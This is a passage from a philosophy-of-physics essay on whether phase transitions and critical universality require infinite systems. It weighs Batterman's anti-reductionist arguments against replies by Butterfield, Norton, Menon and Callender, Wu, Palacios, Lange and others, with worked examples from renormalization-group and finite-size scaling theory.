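The wheel has $N$ equal arcs, alternately red and black. We do not know how often it stops at each angle, only that the probability density changes by at most $M$ per radian. The probabilities of two neighbouring arcs then differ by at most $M(2\pi/N)^2$. Adding up the $N/2$ pairs gives

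$$|P(\text{red})-P(\text{black})|\le\frac{2\pi^2M}{N}$$

Suppose the density is $(1+\cos x)/2\pi$, so that the wheel strongly favours one side and almost never stops near the opposite point. Then $M=1/2\pi$, and with 36 arcs the probabilities of red and black differ by at most 0.087. For any wheel whose density changes no faster than this, the probability of red is between 0.456 and 0.544, whatever the other details of its bias.

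Poincaré proved that the probability of red approaches 1/2 as $N$ grows, but there is no infinite wheel with that probability. As the arcs get narrower, the colour at most points on the rim keeps switching and approaches no limit. Norton describes the same failure for a square divided into ever finer black and white cells, which never becomes grey. The wheel, like the growing spheres, therefore has a limiting value but no limiting system.

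The central limit theorem allows a similar guarantee for sums of random numbers. In the early 1940s Andrew Berry and Carl-Gustav Esseen independently found a bound on how far such a sum can be from a Gaussian. Let $F_n(x)$ be the probability that the sum of $n$ independent variables, shifted to mean zero and rescaled to variance one, is at most $x$, and let $\Phi(x)$ be the same probability for a Gaussian. If the variables all have the same distribution, then for every $x$

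$$|F_n(x)-\Phi(x)|\le\frac{C\rho}{\sigma^3\sqrt n}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of one variable, $\rho$ is the average cubed distance from its mean, and one can take $C=0.5$. For waiting times with an exponential distribution, $\rho/\sigma^3=12/e-2\approx2.41$. A sum of 10,000 waiting times is therefore within about 0.012 of the Gaussian at every point. The true gap is smaller still, about 0.0013.

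For tosses of a fair coin $\rho/\sigma^3=1$, and the bound for 10,000 tosses is 0.005. The distribution functions of the two rescaled sums can therefore differ by at most about 0.017, although single waiting times and single tosses have very different distributions. This is a precise statement of universality for finite systems. It uses the Gaussian, which is a fixed point of the RG, only as a function to compare the sums with, and it doesn't require adding up infinitely many waiting times.

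These examples refute the general claim that one can explain shared behaviour only with an infinite system, but they do not settle whether it holds for fluids and magnets. The Berry–Esseen bound assumes independent variables, and spins near a critical point are not independent. Mathematicians have no comparable bound on how far a finite magnet is from the large-scale limit of the three-dimensional Ising model, because they have not rigorously established that limit. Simulations and experiments provide good evidence that large samples behave as the limit predicts, but this evidence is weaker than a theorem bounding the error in advance.

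### Where the critics differ, and what Batterman replies

Norton and Butterfield agree that real matter is finite and that phase transitions are compatible with reduction, but they disagree about the value of infinite systems. Butterfield considers the infinite limit indispensable for deducing emergence in the strong sense, and he treats infinite systems as legitimate mathematical objects. For instance, a finite quantum system has only one equilibrium state at a given temperature, which makes it hard to represent coexisting phases, whereas an infinite system can have several such states. Norton thinks an infinite system adds nothing at best and is misleading at worst. The disagreement matters more for coexisting phases than for critical exponents, which one can calculate from the limits of finite systems' properties.

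They also locate emergence differently. Norton's *Confusions over Reduction and Emergence in the Physics of Phase Transitions* locates it in the difference between few components and many. One can derive the ideal gas law by working out the average pressure from a single molecule and multiplying by the number of molecules. The same approach fails for critical phenomena. Mean-field theory treats a few spins in the average field of the rest and gets the wrong critical exponents. Phase transitions are therefore emergent relative to small groups of molecules. But a theory of many molecules is still a molecular theory, and Norton holds that thermodynamics reduces to it. A physicist who says that "more is different" and a philosopher who defends reduction can therefore both be right.

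*Appearing Out of Nowhere* (2014) raises the possible objection that all of Butterfield's examples of emergence with reduction involve limits, so emergence and reduction might still conflict everywhere else. It answers that his main point survives, because he needs to show only that they do not always conflict. The objection matters even less for the dispute with Batterman, since phase transitions are among the examples.

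Batterman has given up part of the position that Butterfield attacks. In 2005 he wrote of real singularities in physical systems. In a 2010 paper that Butterfield quotes, he calls this way of speaking sloppy and prefers to talk of a "genuine qualitative change in the system at a given scale". In that paper he also accepts that a kettle contains a finite number of molecules. He and his critics now largely agree on this point.

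But Batterman also writes in that paper that "no de-idealizing story is possible even in principle", meaning that we cannot recover the explanation by gradually removing the idealization. If the claim is about jumps, Butterfield's functions are a counterexample, because we can replace the infinite $N$ with a finite one and calculate exactly what changes. The Berry–Esseen bound does the same for sums of independent variables. If the claim is only about critical points, it is harder to refute because no comparable calculation exists yet, though that is no evidence that one is impossible in principle.

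Batterman gave a better reply in 2017, when he challenged others to find a fixed point without infinitely many rounds of the RG. Showing that a steep curve resembles a jump does not meet this challenge, because the explanation of universality also uses the fixed point to show why different systems have the same exponents. Norton answers that the exponents come from the flow near the fixed point, where the systems are large but finite. With blocks two spins wide, a cube of $10^{23}$ spins shrinks to a single block after about 25 rounds, so an explanation based on the finite flow can use only those rounds, in which the flow never reaches the fixed point.

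## Menon and Callender on whether fixed points can be explained from finite systems

No finite sample reaches a critical fixed point, so anyone who hopes to explain universality from finite systems must account for the role of fixed points in the explanation. Menon and Callender address easier problems first. They take from Andrew Melnyk a loose notion of reduction, on which a higher-level theory reduces to a lower-level one if the lower-level theory, together with necessary truths such as those of mathematics, can explain all the higher-level theory's laws. They then distinguish three grades of emergence, from weakest to strongest: conceptual novelty, explanatory irreducibility and ontological irreducibility.

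### Three grades of emergence

A higher-level concept is novel if it groups together things that the lower-level theory does not. Menon and Callender's example is "can opener". No molecular description fits all can openers and nothing else, but can openers still exist. "Phase transition" seems to be such a concept. In the statistical mechanics of finite systems, ice melting at 273 K differs only in degree from ice warming at 260 K, because the free energy is smooth in both cases.

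The textbook definition, a singularity in an infinite system, doesn't quite match the thermodynamic concept either. Systems held together by gravity have no well-defined thermodynamic limit, and a cluster of sodium atoms is too small for one to be appropriate, yet both can change abruptly. Physicists have therefore proposed definitions that apply to finite systems. One of them considers an isolated system with a fixed energy $E$. If $\Omega(E)$ counts the states with that energy, the entropy and temperature are

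$$S=k\ln\Omega(E),\qquad \frac1T=\frac{dS}{dE}$$

Adding energy usually raises the temperature, but under this definition a first-order transition (one with latent heat, such as melting) occurs where adding energy lowers it, so the graph of $T$ against $E$ bends back.

A simple model of a small cluster shows how this can happen. Suppose the whole cluster is either solid or liquid, its heat capacity is $C$ in both states, and melting it takes an energy $Q$. At the same total energy, the liquid cluster is colder than the solid one by $Q/C$, because some of its energy has gone into melting. As the total energy rises, the cluster spends more time as a liquid, so its average temperature falls if $Q$ is large enough. In larger systems with short-range forces, solid and liquid exist side by side, and the bend flattens towards the plateau at the melting point.

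This definition does not cover critical points, where there is no latent heat. Menon and Callender report that physicists have had some success extending it to these points, and that a related definition, based on the pattern of the partition function's complex zeros, classifies both kinds of transition. They conclude that phase transitions are, strictly speaking, conceptually novel, since no definition in statistical mechanics matches the thermodynamic concept exactly, but not if we accept a partial match. Either way, they do not think conceptual novelty threatens reduction. Temperature also has different microscopic bases in different materials, so a standard for reduction that ruled out novel concepts would rule out almost all of thermodynamics.

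Explanatory irreducibility is more serious. It occurs when a higher-level model works but the lower-level theory cannot explain why. Menon and Callender illustrate a successful explanation with extensive quantities, such as energy, which double when a system doubles in size. No finite system has exactly extensive energy, because the atoms at its surface have fewer neighbours than those inside. But the surface grows as the square of the width and the volume as the cube. In a cubic block $10^8$ atoms wide, only about six atoms in a hundred million are on the surface, which explains why physicists can treat its energy as extensive. Menon and Callender think that Butterfield's step functions explain the singularities of a single magnet in the same way, and conclude that these singularities are not explanatorily irreducible.

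The strongest grade, ontological irreducibility, requires that the lower-level theory cannot even describe the phenomenon. A mind–body dualist makes a claim of this kind about neuroscience and the soul. Menon and Callender read Batterman's 2005 defence of real discontinuities in this way, and they respond by looking at how a gas condenses. A gas compressed slightly beyond its condensation pressure stays a gas until a large enough droplet forms by chance. If each unit of surface costs a free energy $\sigma$ and each unit of liquid volume saves $g$, a droplet of radius $r$ changes the free energy by

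$$\Delta F=4\pi r^2\sigma-\frac43\pi r^3g$$

Droplets smaller than $r=2\sigma/g$ tend to shrink, and larger ones tend to grow until liquid replaces the vapor. The density jumps on a pressure–volume diagram only because the diagram leaves out this process. Simulations of finite Ising lattices reproduce the process with clusters of flipped spins, so statistical mechanics can describe it.

Menon and Callender add that real discontinuities would not settle the matter either, because the entropy of an isolated finite system can also have singularities. This point is less convincing, as they partly concede in a note, because those singularities become weaker as the system grows, and nobody could detect them in data from a sample of ordinary size.

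### The case they make against themselves

Butterfield's step functions deal with one magnet at a time, whereas universality is a fact about a class of systems. Menon and Callender raise this problem for their own side. Showing that many finite systems end up near one another after repeated coarse-graining would reveal universality again, in the space of Hamiltonians, but would not explain it. The general reason infinite systems at their critical points converge is that the same fixed point attracts them. Finite systems never reach that point, and a point "cannot be 'almost' a fixed point". Replacing the infinite $N$ with a large finite one therefore seems to remove the explanation.

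This is Batterman's argument for explanatory irreducibility, which Margaret Morrison also defends. In a 2015 passage quoted in *Taking Reductionism to the Limit* (Saatsi and Reutlinger 2018), she accepts that the flow near a fixed point is informative about finite systems but insists that "the fixed point itself requires the limit".

### Adding the size of the system to the flow

Menon and Callender include finite systems in the RG flow from the start. When we coarse-grain a finite lattice, the number of sites $N$ falls, so $1/N$ grows. By the usual definition, $1/N$ is then a relevant parameter, like the distance from the critical temperature. Infinite systems make up the surface $1/N=0$ in the enlarged space, and the critical fixed points all lie on this surface. A finite system starts slightly off it and eventually moves away.

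The mathematics is simpler with the width $L$, measured in atomic spacings. Coarse-graining by a total factor $s$ reduces the width to $L/s$, so $1/L$ grows by a factor of $s$. The quantity to follow is the susceptibility $\chi$, which measures how strongly the magnetization responds to a small magnetic field. In an infinite magnet it diverges as $|t|^{-\gamma}$, where $\gamma=\nu(2-\eta)$. With the size included, it obeys

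$$\chi\left(t,\tfrac1L\right)=s^{\gamma/\nu}\,\chi\left(s^{1/\nu}t,\;\tfrac sL\right)$$

We can choose $s=L$, which shrinks the whole sample to a single block:

$$\chi\left(t,\tfrac1L\right)=L^{\gamma/\nu}f\left(L^{1/\nu}t\right)$$

The function $f$ depends on the shape of the sample and on conditions at its surface, but it is smooth because a single block has no phase transition. It has a peak at some value $x_0$. The scaling relations for the peak follow directly:

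$$\chi_{\max}\propto L^{\gamma/\nu},\qquad t_{\max}=x_0\,L^{-1/\nu}$$

In the three-dimensional Ising class, $\gamma/\nu$ is about 1.964 and $1/\nu$ about 1.587. Doubling the width of a sample therefore makes the peak 3.9 times as high and brings it three times as close to the critical temperature of the infinite system.

Physicists call the change from infinite-looking to visibly finite behaviour finite-size crossover. It happens when the correlation length becomes comparable to the width of the sample. If we ignore numerical factors of order one, the correlation length is $|t|^{-\nu}$ atomic spacings, so the crossover occurs at

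$$|t|\approx L^{-1/\nu}$$

In a cube of fluid $10^8$ molecules across, or about three centimetres wide for water, the crossover comes at a reduced temperature of about $2\times10^{-13}$. For water, that is roughly a ten-billionth of a kelvin from the critical temperature. Farther from the critical temperature than this, the sample behaves almost exactly as an infinite one would.

No experiment has come close to detecting rounding this small. The Space Shuttle measurement on helium reached a reduced temperature of about $10^{-9}$, more than 4,000 times the estimate for the fluid. For a helium sample of the same width, the XY exponents give an estimate of about $10^{-12}$, several hundred times too small to detect. In an ordinary fluid on Earth, gravity distorts the transition well before the temperature is close enough to critical for the sample's size to matter.

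The rounding is easy to see in small systems. A lattice 100 spins wide crosses over at a reduced temperature of about $7\times10^{-4}$, which simulations can easily reach. Physicists can therefore test the theory's predictions about finite systems, including how the peak in $\chi$ should move and grow as they enlarge the lattice.

Crossover theory explains why we can treat a particular large sample as infinite. Menon and Callender recognize that this explanation refers to the fixed point, and that the worry about universality concerns exactly this reference. They reply that locating a fixed point doesn't involve an idealization, because physicists working out the flow represent finite systems as finite and infinite systems as infinite. An idealization comes in only when someone models a real, finite magnet as infinite, and crossover theory justifies that step. On their view, explaining universality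 requires considering infinite systems, but it doesn't require representing any finite system as infinite.

### Is anything "almost" a fixed point?

Menon and Callender concede more than they need to. Although a Hamiltonian either is or isn't a fixed point, a round of the RG can change it by a little or a lot. In the first-order calculation for the triangular lattice, each round multiplies a small distance from $K^*$ by 1.62. A coupling that starts a millionth away from $K^*$ therefore moves by less than a millionth in the next round, and it stays nearly fixed for most of the roughly 24 rounds it takes to get a tenth away. A lattice that was originally $10^8$ spins wide is still nearly 190 blocks wide by then.

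In *Phase Transitions*, Palacios makes this point in general terms in response to Menon and Callender's remark. Palacios argues that the debate has confused two limits, an infinite number of particles $N$ and an infinite number of rounds, and that the order in which we take them matters. If $N$ goes to infinity first, a critical system converges to the critical fixed point as the rounds continue, but if the number of rounds goes to infinity while $N$ is finite, the system ends up at complete order or complete disorder. With a finite system, we should therefore stop after enough rounds to remove the irrelevant details but before the blocks become comparable in size to the sample. By then the system is close to what Palacios calls an effective fixed point, and we can calculate accurate exponents from the flow around it.

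Palacios offers this as an answer to Batterman's challenge to find a fixed point without infinitely many rounds. The evidence includes an argument by Wilson and Kogut for an idealized case and a 1984 simulation of the Ising model by Pawley, Swendsen, Wallace and Wilson. In the simulation, a finite lattice approached the behaviour of an infinite one after two rounds and drifted away after further rounds, as crossover theory predicts.

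The challenge also has a more direct answer. Physicists often find fixed points by solving an equation instead of applying the RG repeatedly. The value of $K^*$ for the triangular lattice came from such an equation, and the calculation behind it involves only two neighbouring triangles, with six spins in total. The lattice has to be infinite only if a system with this coupling is to keep it through endless rounds of the RG. Batterman could fairly object that the equation is approximate, and that an exact treatment of a finite lattice would have to include edge effects.

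Menon and Callender also say that, without fixed points, there seems to be no general reason to expect finite systems to flow towards one another. There is such a reason for sums of independent random numbers, because differences in the third and higher cumulants shrink in every round, and we can state this without mentioning the Gaussian. Magnets are harder because no similar rule holds throughout the space of Hamiltonians. Physicists know how fast the differences between magnets shrink mainly from calculations near the fixed point, so the explanation for magnets depends more on the fixed point.

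### The charge of cheating

Menon and Callender's reply seems to conflict with something they say earlier in the same chapter. When they discuss the singularities of a single system, they consider a quick way to save reduction by counting the thermodynamic limit as part of statistical mechanics. They call this a "cheat" because the theory that is supposed to do the reducing describes a finite number of particles, with surfaces and fluctuations that the limit removes. They add that the thermodynamic limit is mathematically equivalent to a continuum limit, in which ever smaller and more numerous particles fill a fixed volume. They think that anyone who derives thermodynamics in this limit has derived it from continuous matter and not from atoms. But when they discuss fixed points, they rely on the microscopic theory's ability to describe infinite systems.

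If the microscopic theory includes infinite systems, it is unclear why using them to derive singularities would be illegitimate. If it doesn't, it seems illegitimate to treat the fixed points as part of that theory.

One way to reconcile the two passages is to distinguish between deriving a result about infinite systems and applying it to a finite one. Suppose a physicist proves that an infinite magnet has a singularity and says this explains the behaviour of the magnet in the laboratory. The physicist would be cheating by leaving out the reason why the infinite case is a good guide to the finite one. Crossover theory provides that reason, so Menon and Callender's account of universality does not cheat in this sense. However, the quick solution to the problem of singularities would then be incomplete rather than illegitimate, and Menon and Callender could have accepted it once they had added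 Butterfield's argument.

Their point about continuous matter does not fit well with this reading. It may be correct for bulk quantities such as the energy density, but an infinite Ising lattice still consists of separate spins with definite neighbours, and the RG cannot form blocks without them. If the limit replaced atoms with a continuum, Menon and Callender could not say that the flow at $1/N=0$ describes infinite systems in the terms of the microscopic theory.

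Menon and Callender's own definition of reduction offers a better defence, because it allows the lower-level theory to draw on necessary truths. Given the laws of statistical mechanics and a method of coarse-graining, the location of the fixed points is a mathematical question. The answer doesn't require infinite magnets to exist, any more than a proof about infinitely many prime numbers requires infinitely many objects to count. A critic can still ask whether such a mathematical fact explains anything about real magnets, but that objection doesn't depend on how many atoms the magnets contain.

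### Wu's alternative to convergence

Wu argues that convergence to a fixed point is the wrong property to focus on, because physicists obtain critical exponents from the way the flow changes small distances near the fixed point. A Hamiltonian exactly on the critical surface has $t=0$ in every round, so we can't learn how $t$ grows by following its path to the fixed point. To calculate $\nu$, we need Hamiltonians slightly off the critical surface, and these never converge to the critical fixed point. Experimenters likewise measure exponents near the critical temperature, not at it.

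Wu therefore defines universality classes by how long a system stays near a fixed point. Wu says a Hamiltonian has the linearization* property, for a chosen number $n$, if its path stays for at least $n$ consecutive rounds in a given neighbourhood of the fixed point where the linear rule gives sufficiently accurate exponents. A fluid or magnet belongs to the class if, for every such neighbourhood, we can make its path stay there for as many rounds as we like by starting close enough to its critical point.

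Wilson and Kogut's picture of a ball on a hill, which Wu borrows, illustrates the idea. A ball released exactly on a ridge rolls along it to a saddle point and stops. One released slightly to one side rolls almost to the saddle, slows where the ground is nearly flat, and then rolls down to the valley. The closer it starts to the ridge, the longer it stays near the saddle.

Wu proves that this definition picks out the same classes as the usual one if four conditions hold. One is that some off-critical Hamiltonians stay arbitrarily close to the critical one after coarse-graining. Wu bases this condition on Mei Yin's results for the Ising model. Another is that Hamiltonians that start closer to the critical one stay closer. The remaining two concern the shape of the neighbourhood. Wu acknowledges that nobody has shown these conditions to hold in general.

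The condition that closer starting points stay closer is doubtful when an experimenter can vary both temperature and field. In the triangular-lattice calculation, each round multiplies a small temperature difference by 1.62 but a small field by 2.12. Near the fixed point, a temperature difference of 0.010 becomes 0.016 while a field of 0.009 becomes 0.019, so the magnet that started closer to the fixed point ends up farther from it. Wu leaves open how to measure distance and allows the measure to change from round to round, so a suitable choice might restore the condition.

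A larger gap is that Wu takes Hamiltonians off the critical surface to represent finite systems, even though an infinite magnet slightly above its critical temperature is also off the surface, because its correlation length is finite. The proof therefore shows that the explanation doesn't require infinite correlation lengths. To show that it doesn't require infinitely many particles, Wu would also need Menon and Callender's parameter $1/N$, so that starting close to criticality means having a large sample as well as a small $t$. The two arguments complement each other, since Menon and Callender include finite samples in the flow and Wu explains why samples that never reach the fixed point can still reveal the exponents.

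Batterman has objected to Wu that we can't identify the neighbourhood of a fixed point without first having the fixed point. Wu replies that a sequence of off-critical Hamiltonians, each closer to criticality and coarse-grained for more rounds than the last, should approach the fixed point without ever including a critical system. We could also identify the neighbourhood as the region where the calculated exponents agree with measured ones to within a chosen error. This suggestion is less attractive as an explanation, because it uses the measured exponents to choose the region that is supposed to explain them.

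### Indispensable, but not part of the world

Saatsi and Reutlinger instead grant, for the sake of argument, that nobody can explain universality without referring to fixed points, but they deny that this causes trouble for reduction. They complain that Menon and Callender say too little about what kind of explanation the RG provides, and that without such an account it is unclear why the reference to fixed points is harmless.

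Saatsi and Reutlinger base their own answer on a counterfactual account of explanation, which they develop from the work of James Woodward. On this account, to explain something is to derive it from conditions and show how it would have been different if those conditions had been different. The RG does this for critical exponents. If a magnet had two dimensions instead of three, if its spins had three components instead of one, or if its forces had a sufficiently different range, it would be in a different universality class. These are all features of finite magnets. Fixed points are not among the explanatory conditions, because the explanation doesn't cover what would happen if a magnet kept all these features but had a different fixed point. Saatsi and Reutlinger conclude that fixed points are tools for discovering and stating what the exponents depend on, and that we need not believe in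 anything infinite to use them.

Dyson's hierarchical model supports their view. Its fixed point changes when $c$, the number that sets how strongly the large blocks of spins interact, passes $\sqrt2$, and the exponents change with it. Even if the exponents depend on the fixed point, the only way to change the fixed point is to change $c$.

This is an effective reply to anyone who infers from the explanation that the world contains more than finitely many interacting atoms. Saatsi and Reutlinger direct it mainly at Morrison, whom they read as drawing such a conclusion. It is much less effective against Batterman, who agrees that atomic theory is right about what fluids are made of and denies only that it explains their universal behaviour. In a 2019 passage that Wu quotes, Batterman makes a claim about explanation: "the infinite idealization is necessary if one is to locate the fixed points".

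Saatsi and Reutlinger leave the explanatory version open, but they suspect it requires too much. They compare it with the puzzle of the Königsberg bridges. Nobody could cross all seven bridges exactly once in a single walk, because more than two land areas had an odd number of bridges. A physicist could not easily restate that explanation in terms of the atoms in the bridges. If this is enough to make a fact irreducible, then irreducible facts are everywhere, and the RG adds nothing special to the case against reduction.

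The comparison is apt, except that we can count the bridges at each land area, whereas nobody has derived that a real fluid's Hamiltonian flows towards the Ising fixed point. An infinite sample of the fluid would not fill this gap in what physicists have proved.

### What a reduction should have to show

Palacios and Franklin both defend reduction but disagree about how to state it. Palacios thinks Nagel's model is too narrow, because no one can logically deduce a singularity from the theory of a finite system. Palacios combines the model with Thomas Nickles's (1973) idea that one theory can reduce to another through a limit. In the combined model, physicists first take limits of quantities in finite statistical mechanics and then use bridge principles to connect the results to thermodynamics. The limits must also make physical sense, which Palacios takes to mean that the limiting values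 are close to the values for systems of realistic size.

*Against Rigour* (Franklin 2026) argues that formal models of this sort have distracted philosophers from the physics. Someone who objects to the infinite limit will not accept a bridge principle that contains one, so arguing over which bridge principles are permissible is unproductive. Franklin would rather ask whether we can explain from the lower level why it is safe to ignore a given detail. Part of Butterfield's work does this for the number of particles in a magnet, and Franklin thinks that calling the result a Nagelian reduction only obscures what it achieves.

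Franklin mostly discusses first-order transitions such as boiling, but the same question is useful for critical points. Finite-size scaling explains why we can ignore $N$, and it predicts how close to the critical temperature a system must be before $N$ matters. Palacios's requirement that limits make physical sense is much the same, so the disagreement is partly about terminology.

To explain universality, physicists ignore the shapes of molecules and the exact form of the forces between them, as well as the number of particles. They justify ignoring these molecular details by appeal to the irrelevant parameters, and they would need this justification just as much if every sample were infinite.

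## Whether irrelevant details or shared features do the explaining

According to premise 4 of Batterman's argument, the RG explains universality by showing that the details in which systems differ are irrelevant. Marc Lange and Alexander Reutlinger accept that the details are irrelevant but think that what the systems have in common explains universality. The disagreement matters for reduction. David Papineau holds that a higher-level property reduces to physics if everything that has it shares some physical property, which then explains why those things behave alike. If fluids and magnets share such a property, Batterman cannot base autonomy on the lack of one.

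### A fluid on a lattice

Batterman and Rice (2014), in *Minimal Model Explanations*, discuss models that leave out almost everything about a real system but still reproduce some of its large-scale behaviour. They argue that such a model is explanatory because of an account of why the omitted details are irrelevant, not because of any features it shares with the system.

Their main example is the lattice gas automaton, which Uriel Frisch, Brosl Hasslacher and Yves Pomeau introduced in 1986 as a way of simulating fluids. Identical particles occupy the points of a lattice on which each point has six neighbours. All the particles have the same speed, and at most one particle at each point can travel in each of the six directions. Every tick of the clock has two steps:

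1. Each particle moves to the next point in its direction of travel.
2. Some of the particles that meet there collide. Two that meet head-on leave in opposite directions along one of the other two lines through the point, chosen at random. Three that arrive at 120 degrees to one another go back the way they came. All others pass straight through.

The collisions conserve the number of particles and their total momentum. Otherwise, they are nothing like collisions between molecules, which can move at any speed and in any direction.

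Averaging over large blocks of the lattice gives a density and a flow velocity. If a steady force pushes the particles along a channel, the velocity varies across the channel as it does in a real fluid. For a slow, steady flow in a channel of width $w$, a force $G$ per unit volume balances the drag from the viscosity $\zeta$, so the speed $u$ at a distance $y$ from one wall obeys

$$\zeta\frac{d^2u}{dy^2}=-G,\qquad u(y)=\frac{G}{2\zeta}\,y(w-y)$$

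This curve is a parabola. A quarter of the way across, the fluid moves at three quarters of its top speed, whether it is water or air. Viscosity differs between fluids but affects only the overall speed. McKenna (2021), in *Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations*, cites simulations from 1989 in which the automaton reproduced the parabola accurately.

Some features of the lattice do matter. In the derivation of the flow equations, the directions $\theta_i$ in which particles can travel enter through sums such as

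$$\sum_i\cos^4(\theta_i-\theta)=\begin{cases}\tfrac32+\tfrac12\cos4\theta & \text{four directions}\\[2pt] \tfrac94 & \text{six directions}\end{cases}$$

where $\theta$ is the angle of any line we choose. On a square lattice the sum is 2 along an axis and 1 along a diagonal, so the simulated fluid would flow differently at different angles to the lattice. With six directions the sum is the same at every angle.

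Batterman and Rice list locality, conservation and symmetry as the features that the automaton and real fluids have in common. They argue that an explanation of the shared behaviour must answer three questions:

1. Why are these common features necessary for the behaviour?
2. Why are the remaining details irrelevant to it?
3. Why do such different systems have these features in common?

Batterman and Rice think that merely pointing out that the model and the fluid share the features answers none of these questions. They argue that one has to show that both belong to the same universality class, and they propose to do this with Kadanoff's block transformation.

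Flow through a pipe is not a critical phenomenon, so the case for a common class is different. Frisch, Hasslacher and Pomeau derived the flow equations by averaging over many particles and using the conservation laws, without looking for a critical fixed point. Their derivation still answers the second question for the automaton, because it shows which parts of the collision rules affect the form of the equations and which affect only the viscosity.

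### Lange's three objections

One objection in Lange's reply, *On “Minimal Model Explanations”* (2015), is that membership in a class is symmetric. If the automaton explains how water flows because both belong to the same class, then water should also explain how the automaton flows. But scientists do not explain simple models by citing messy real systems.

McKenna answers that Batterman and Rice want to explain a pattern across many systems, and that in such an explanation neither the model nor any particular fluid explains the other. This removes the asymmetry but gives up part of the original claim. Batterman and Rice had asked what makes the models explanatory, whereas on McKenna's reading the argument that places the model and the fluids in one class explains the pattern. The automaton is then one member of the class, useful because it is easy to simulate.

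Lange also objects that reaching the same fixed point is itself a common feature, so Batterman and Rice's account is the kind of account they reject. McKenna grants that one can call it a common feature but argues that it explains nothing without an account of what the transformation removes.

The two descriptions are closer than this exchange suggests. Let $c$ stand for the features that a set of systems share, $v$ for the features in which they differ, and $E(c,v)$ for their critical exponents. If the differences are irrelevant, then $E(c,v)=E(c,v')$ for all values $v$ and $v'$. $E$ then depends on $c$ alone, so the shared features are sufficient. Franklin also notes this implication. Neither irrelevance nor sufficiency follows from the observation that the systems share $c$. Fluids and magnets share many features, such as containing electrons, and someone has to work out which of these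 features determine the exponents.

Lange's remaining objection is that an explanation can succeed without answering every question it raises. If a symmetry explains how a fluid behaves, we may still ask why the symmetry holds, but the explanation is complete even if we don't know the answer.

### Reutlinger's comparison with the gas law

Reutlinger argues that RG explanations follow an ordinary strategy of explaining common behaviour by common properties. He compares them with Papineau's example, the ideal gas law. For $N$ atoms of mass $m$ in a volume $V$, the pressure $P$ is given by

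$$PV=\tfrac23\,N\left\langle\tfrac12mv^2\right\rangle$$

Gases at the same temperature have the same average kinetic energy per atom, so equal numbers of atoms in equal volumes exert the same pressure. A xenon atom is about 33 times as heavy as a helium atom and, at the same temperature, moves about 5.7 times more slowly. It therefore hits the wall 5.7 times less often but delivers 5.7 times as much momentum each time.

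Reutlinger says that dimension and the symmetry of the order parameter play the same role in critical phenomena as kinetic energy does in gases. Batterman had objected in 2000 that these properties are not sufficient to produce the universal behaviour. Reutlinger answers that kinetic energy is not sufficient for the gas law either, since one also needs the laws of mechanics, statistical assumptions and a principle connecting kinetic energy with temperature. For him, a common property need only be an indispensable part of the explanation.

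This is a good answer to the objection about sufficiency, but the gas example also shows that atomic mass is irrelevant. Kinetic energy explains why helium and xenon exert the same pressure only because the mass of the atoms cancels in the calculation. If pressure depended separately on mass, the gases would still have the same average kinetic energy, but this would not explain why they behave alike.

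Rodriguez (2021), in *Idealizations and Analogies*, draws a distinction like the one in Batterman's first premise. One can explain a particular fluid's exponents by citing its dimension, the number of components of its order parameter, and the generalization that all such systems have those exponents. This takes the generalization for granted, whereas an explanation of universality has to explain it.

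Membership in a basin of attraction is a more promising common feature. If we define a universality class as the systems that share certain exponents, then citing membership to explain those exponents is circular. Defining the class as a basin of attraction avoids the circularity, because one can in principle find out where a Hamiltonian flows without measuring any exponent. But strictly speaking, no finite sample lies in the basin of the critical fixed point. A property shared by real samples would have to be something like Wu's linearization\* property, which is staying near the fixed point for many rounds of renormalization.

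### Do the common features need explaining?

Lange also finds support in Michael Fisher, who compared a good model to a political cartoon that captures a face in a few strokes by emphasizing its most important features. Batterman agrees that Fisher is talking about common features, but asks why those features are the important ones. Citing dimension and symmetry does not explain why critical behaviour depends on them and on little else.

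This reply raises the worry of a regress, because if common features need explaining, whatever explains them might too. The worry comes from the third of Batterman and Rice's questions, why different systems have the features in common. The RG does not answer that question for dimension, since a lump of iron has three dimensions for reasons unrelated to coarse-graining, but Lange is right that the explanation can succeed without those reasons.

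In his later reply, Batterman needs to answer only the first question, why these features matter. A derivation that connects dimension with the exponents answers it whether or not we know why the system has that dimension, so there is no regress. The derivation also assumes short-range forces. Molecular physics explains why fluids meet this condition. The energy of attraction between neutral molecules falls off as the inverse sixth power of the distance between them, which is fast enough to count as short-range.

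Lange's own example of an explanation by common features is diffusion through a uniform medium in two dimensions, following an argument by John Herschel. Suppose that a particle's displacements $x$ and $y$ in two perpendicular directions are independent, and that no direction is special. The probability density must then satisfy

$$f(x)\,f(y)=F(x^2+y^2)$$

The only smooth solutions that are probability densities are Gaussian, with $f(x)\propto e^{-x^2/2\sigma^2}$. This derivation uses no limit and no molecular details. If the medium has these properties, they explain why diffusion in different liquids produces the same curve.

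But other systems acquire the same properties only at large scales. For example, a particle might step one unit north, south, east or west at random. After one step $x$ and $y$ are not independent, since one of them is always zero, and the four directions stand out. The fourth cumulant, divided by the fourth power of the standard deviation, is $-1$ along an axis and $-2$ along a diagonal. After 100 steps these numbers are $-0.01$ and $-0.02$, so the distribution is almost Gaussian and looks nearly the same in every direction. The central limit theorem explains why the walk acquires the common features that Herschel's argument assumes.

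The lattice gas automaton is similar. A real fluid at rest has no preferred direction, whereas the automaton has six. They share full rotational symmetry only in their equations for large-scale flow, and we need a calculation to find that six directions are enough for this and four are not. Lange can still say that the model and the fluid share a symmetry, but we find it by showing that some details of the lattice disappear from the equations, which is Batterman's point.

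### Which version of the RG explains universality?

Paul Mainwood complained in a 2006 doctoral thesis that philosophers conflate two versions of the RG: real-space methods, which use blocks of spins, and momentum-space (or field-theoretic) methods. As Franklin reports the argument, physicists using real-space methods drop some of the interactions that coarse-graining adds, to keep the Hamiltonian in its original form, and they have some freedom to choose the transformation for each model. According to Mainwood, real-space methods do not explain universality, because physicists can derive it with them only by imposing the same transformation on every member of a class.

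The complaint has most force against approximate calculations, since in exact ones the choice among suitable transformations should not affect the exponents.

Franklin has a more basic objection. A real-space calculation usually starts from the Ising model, which was designed to represent magnets. The calculation can show that some details of a magnet are irrelevant, such as the ratio of interaction strengths in Kadanoff's stability argument. But it doesn't follow that everything that distinguishes a fluid from a magnet is irrelevant too. Franklin says Batterman's case would be much more convincing if someone could make a similar argument for the change from a magnet to a fluid.

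The closest thing to such an argument is the lattice gas of Lee and Yang, a different model from the lattice gas automaton. It divides space into cells that are either empty ($\rho_i=0$) or occupied by one molecule ($\rho_i=1$). Neighbouring molecules attract each other with energy $4J$, and $\mu$ is the chemical potential, which controls how many molecules there are. If we write $\rho_i=(1+s_i)/2$ and each cell has $q$ neighbours, then

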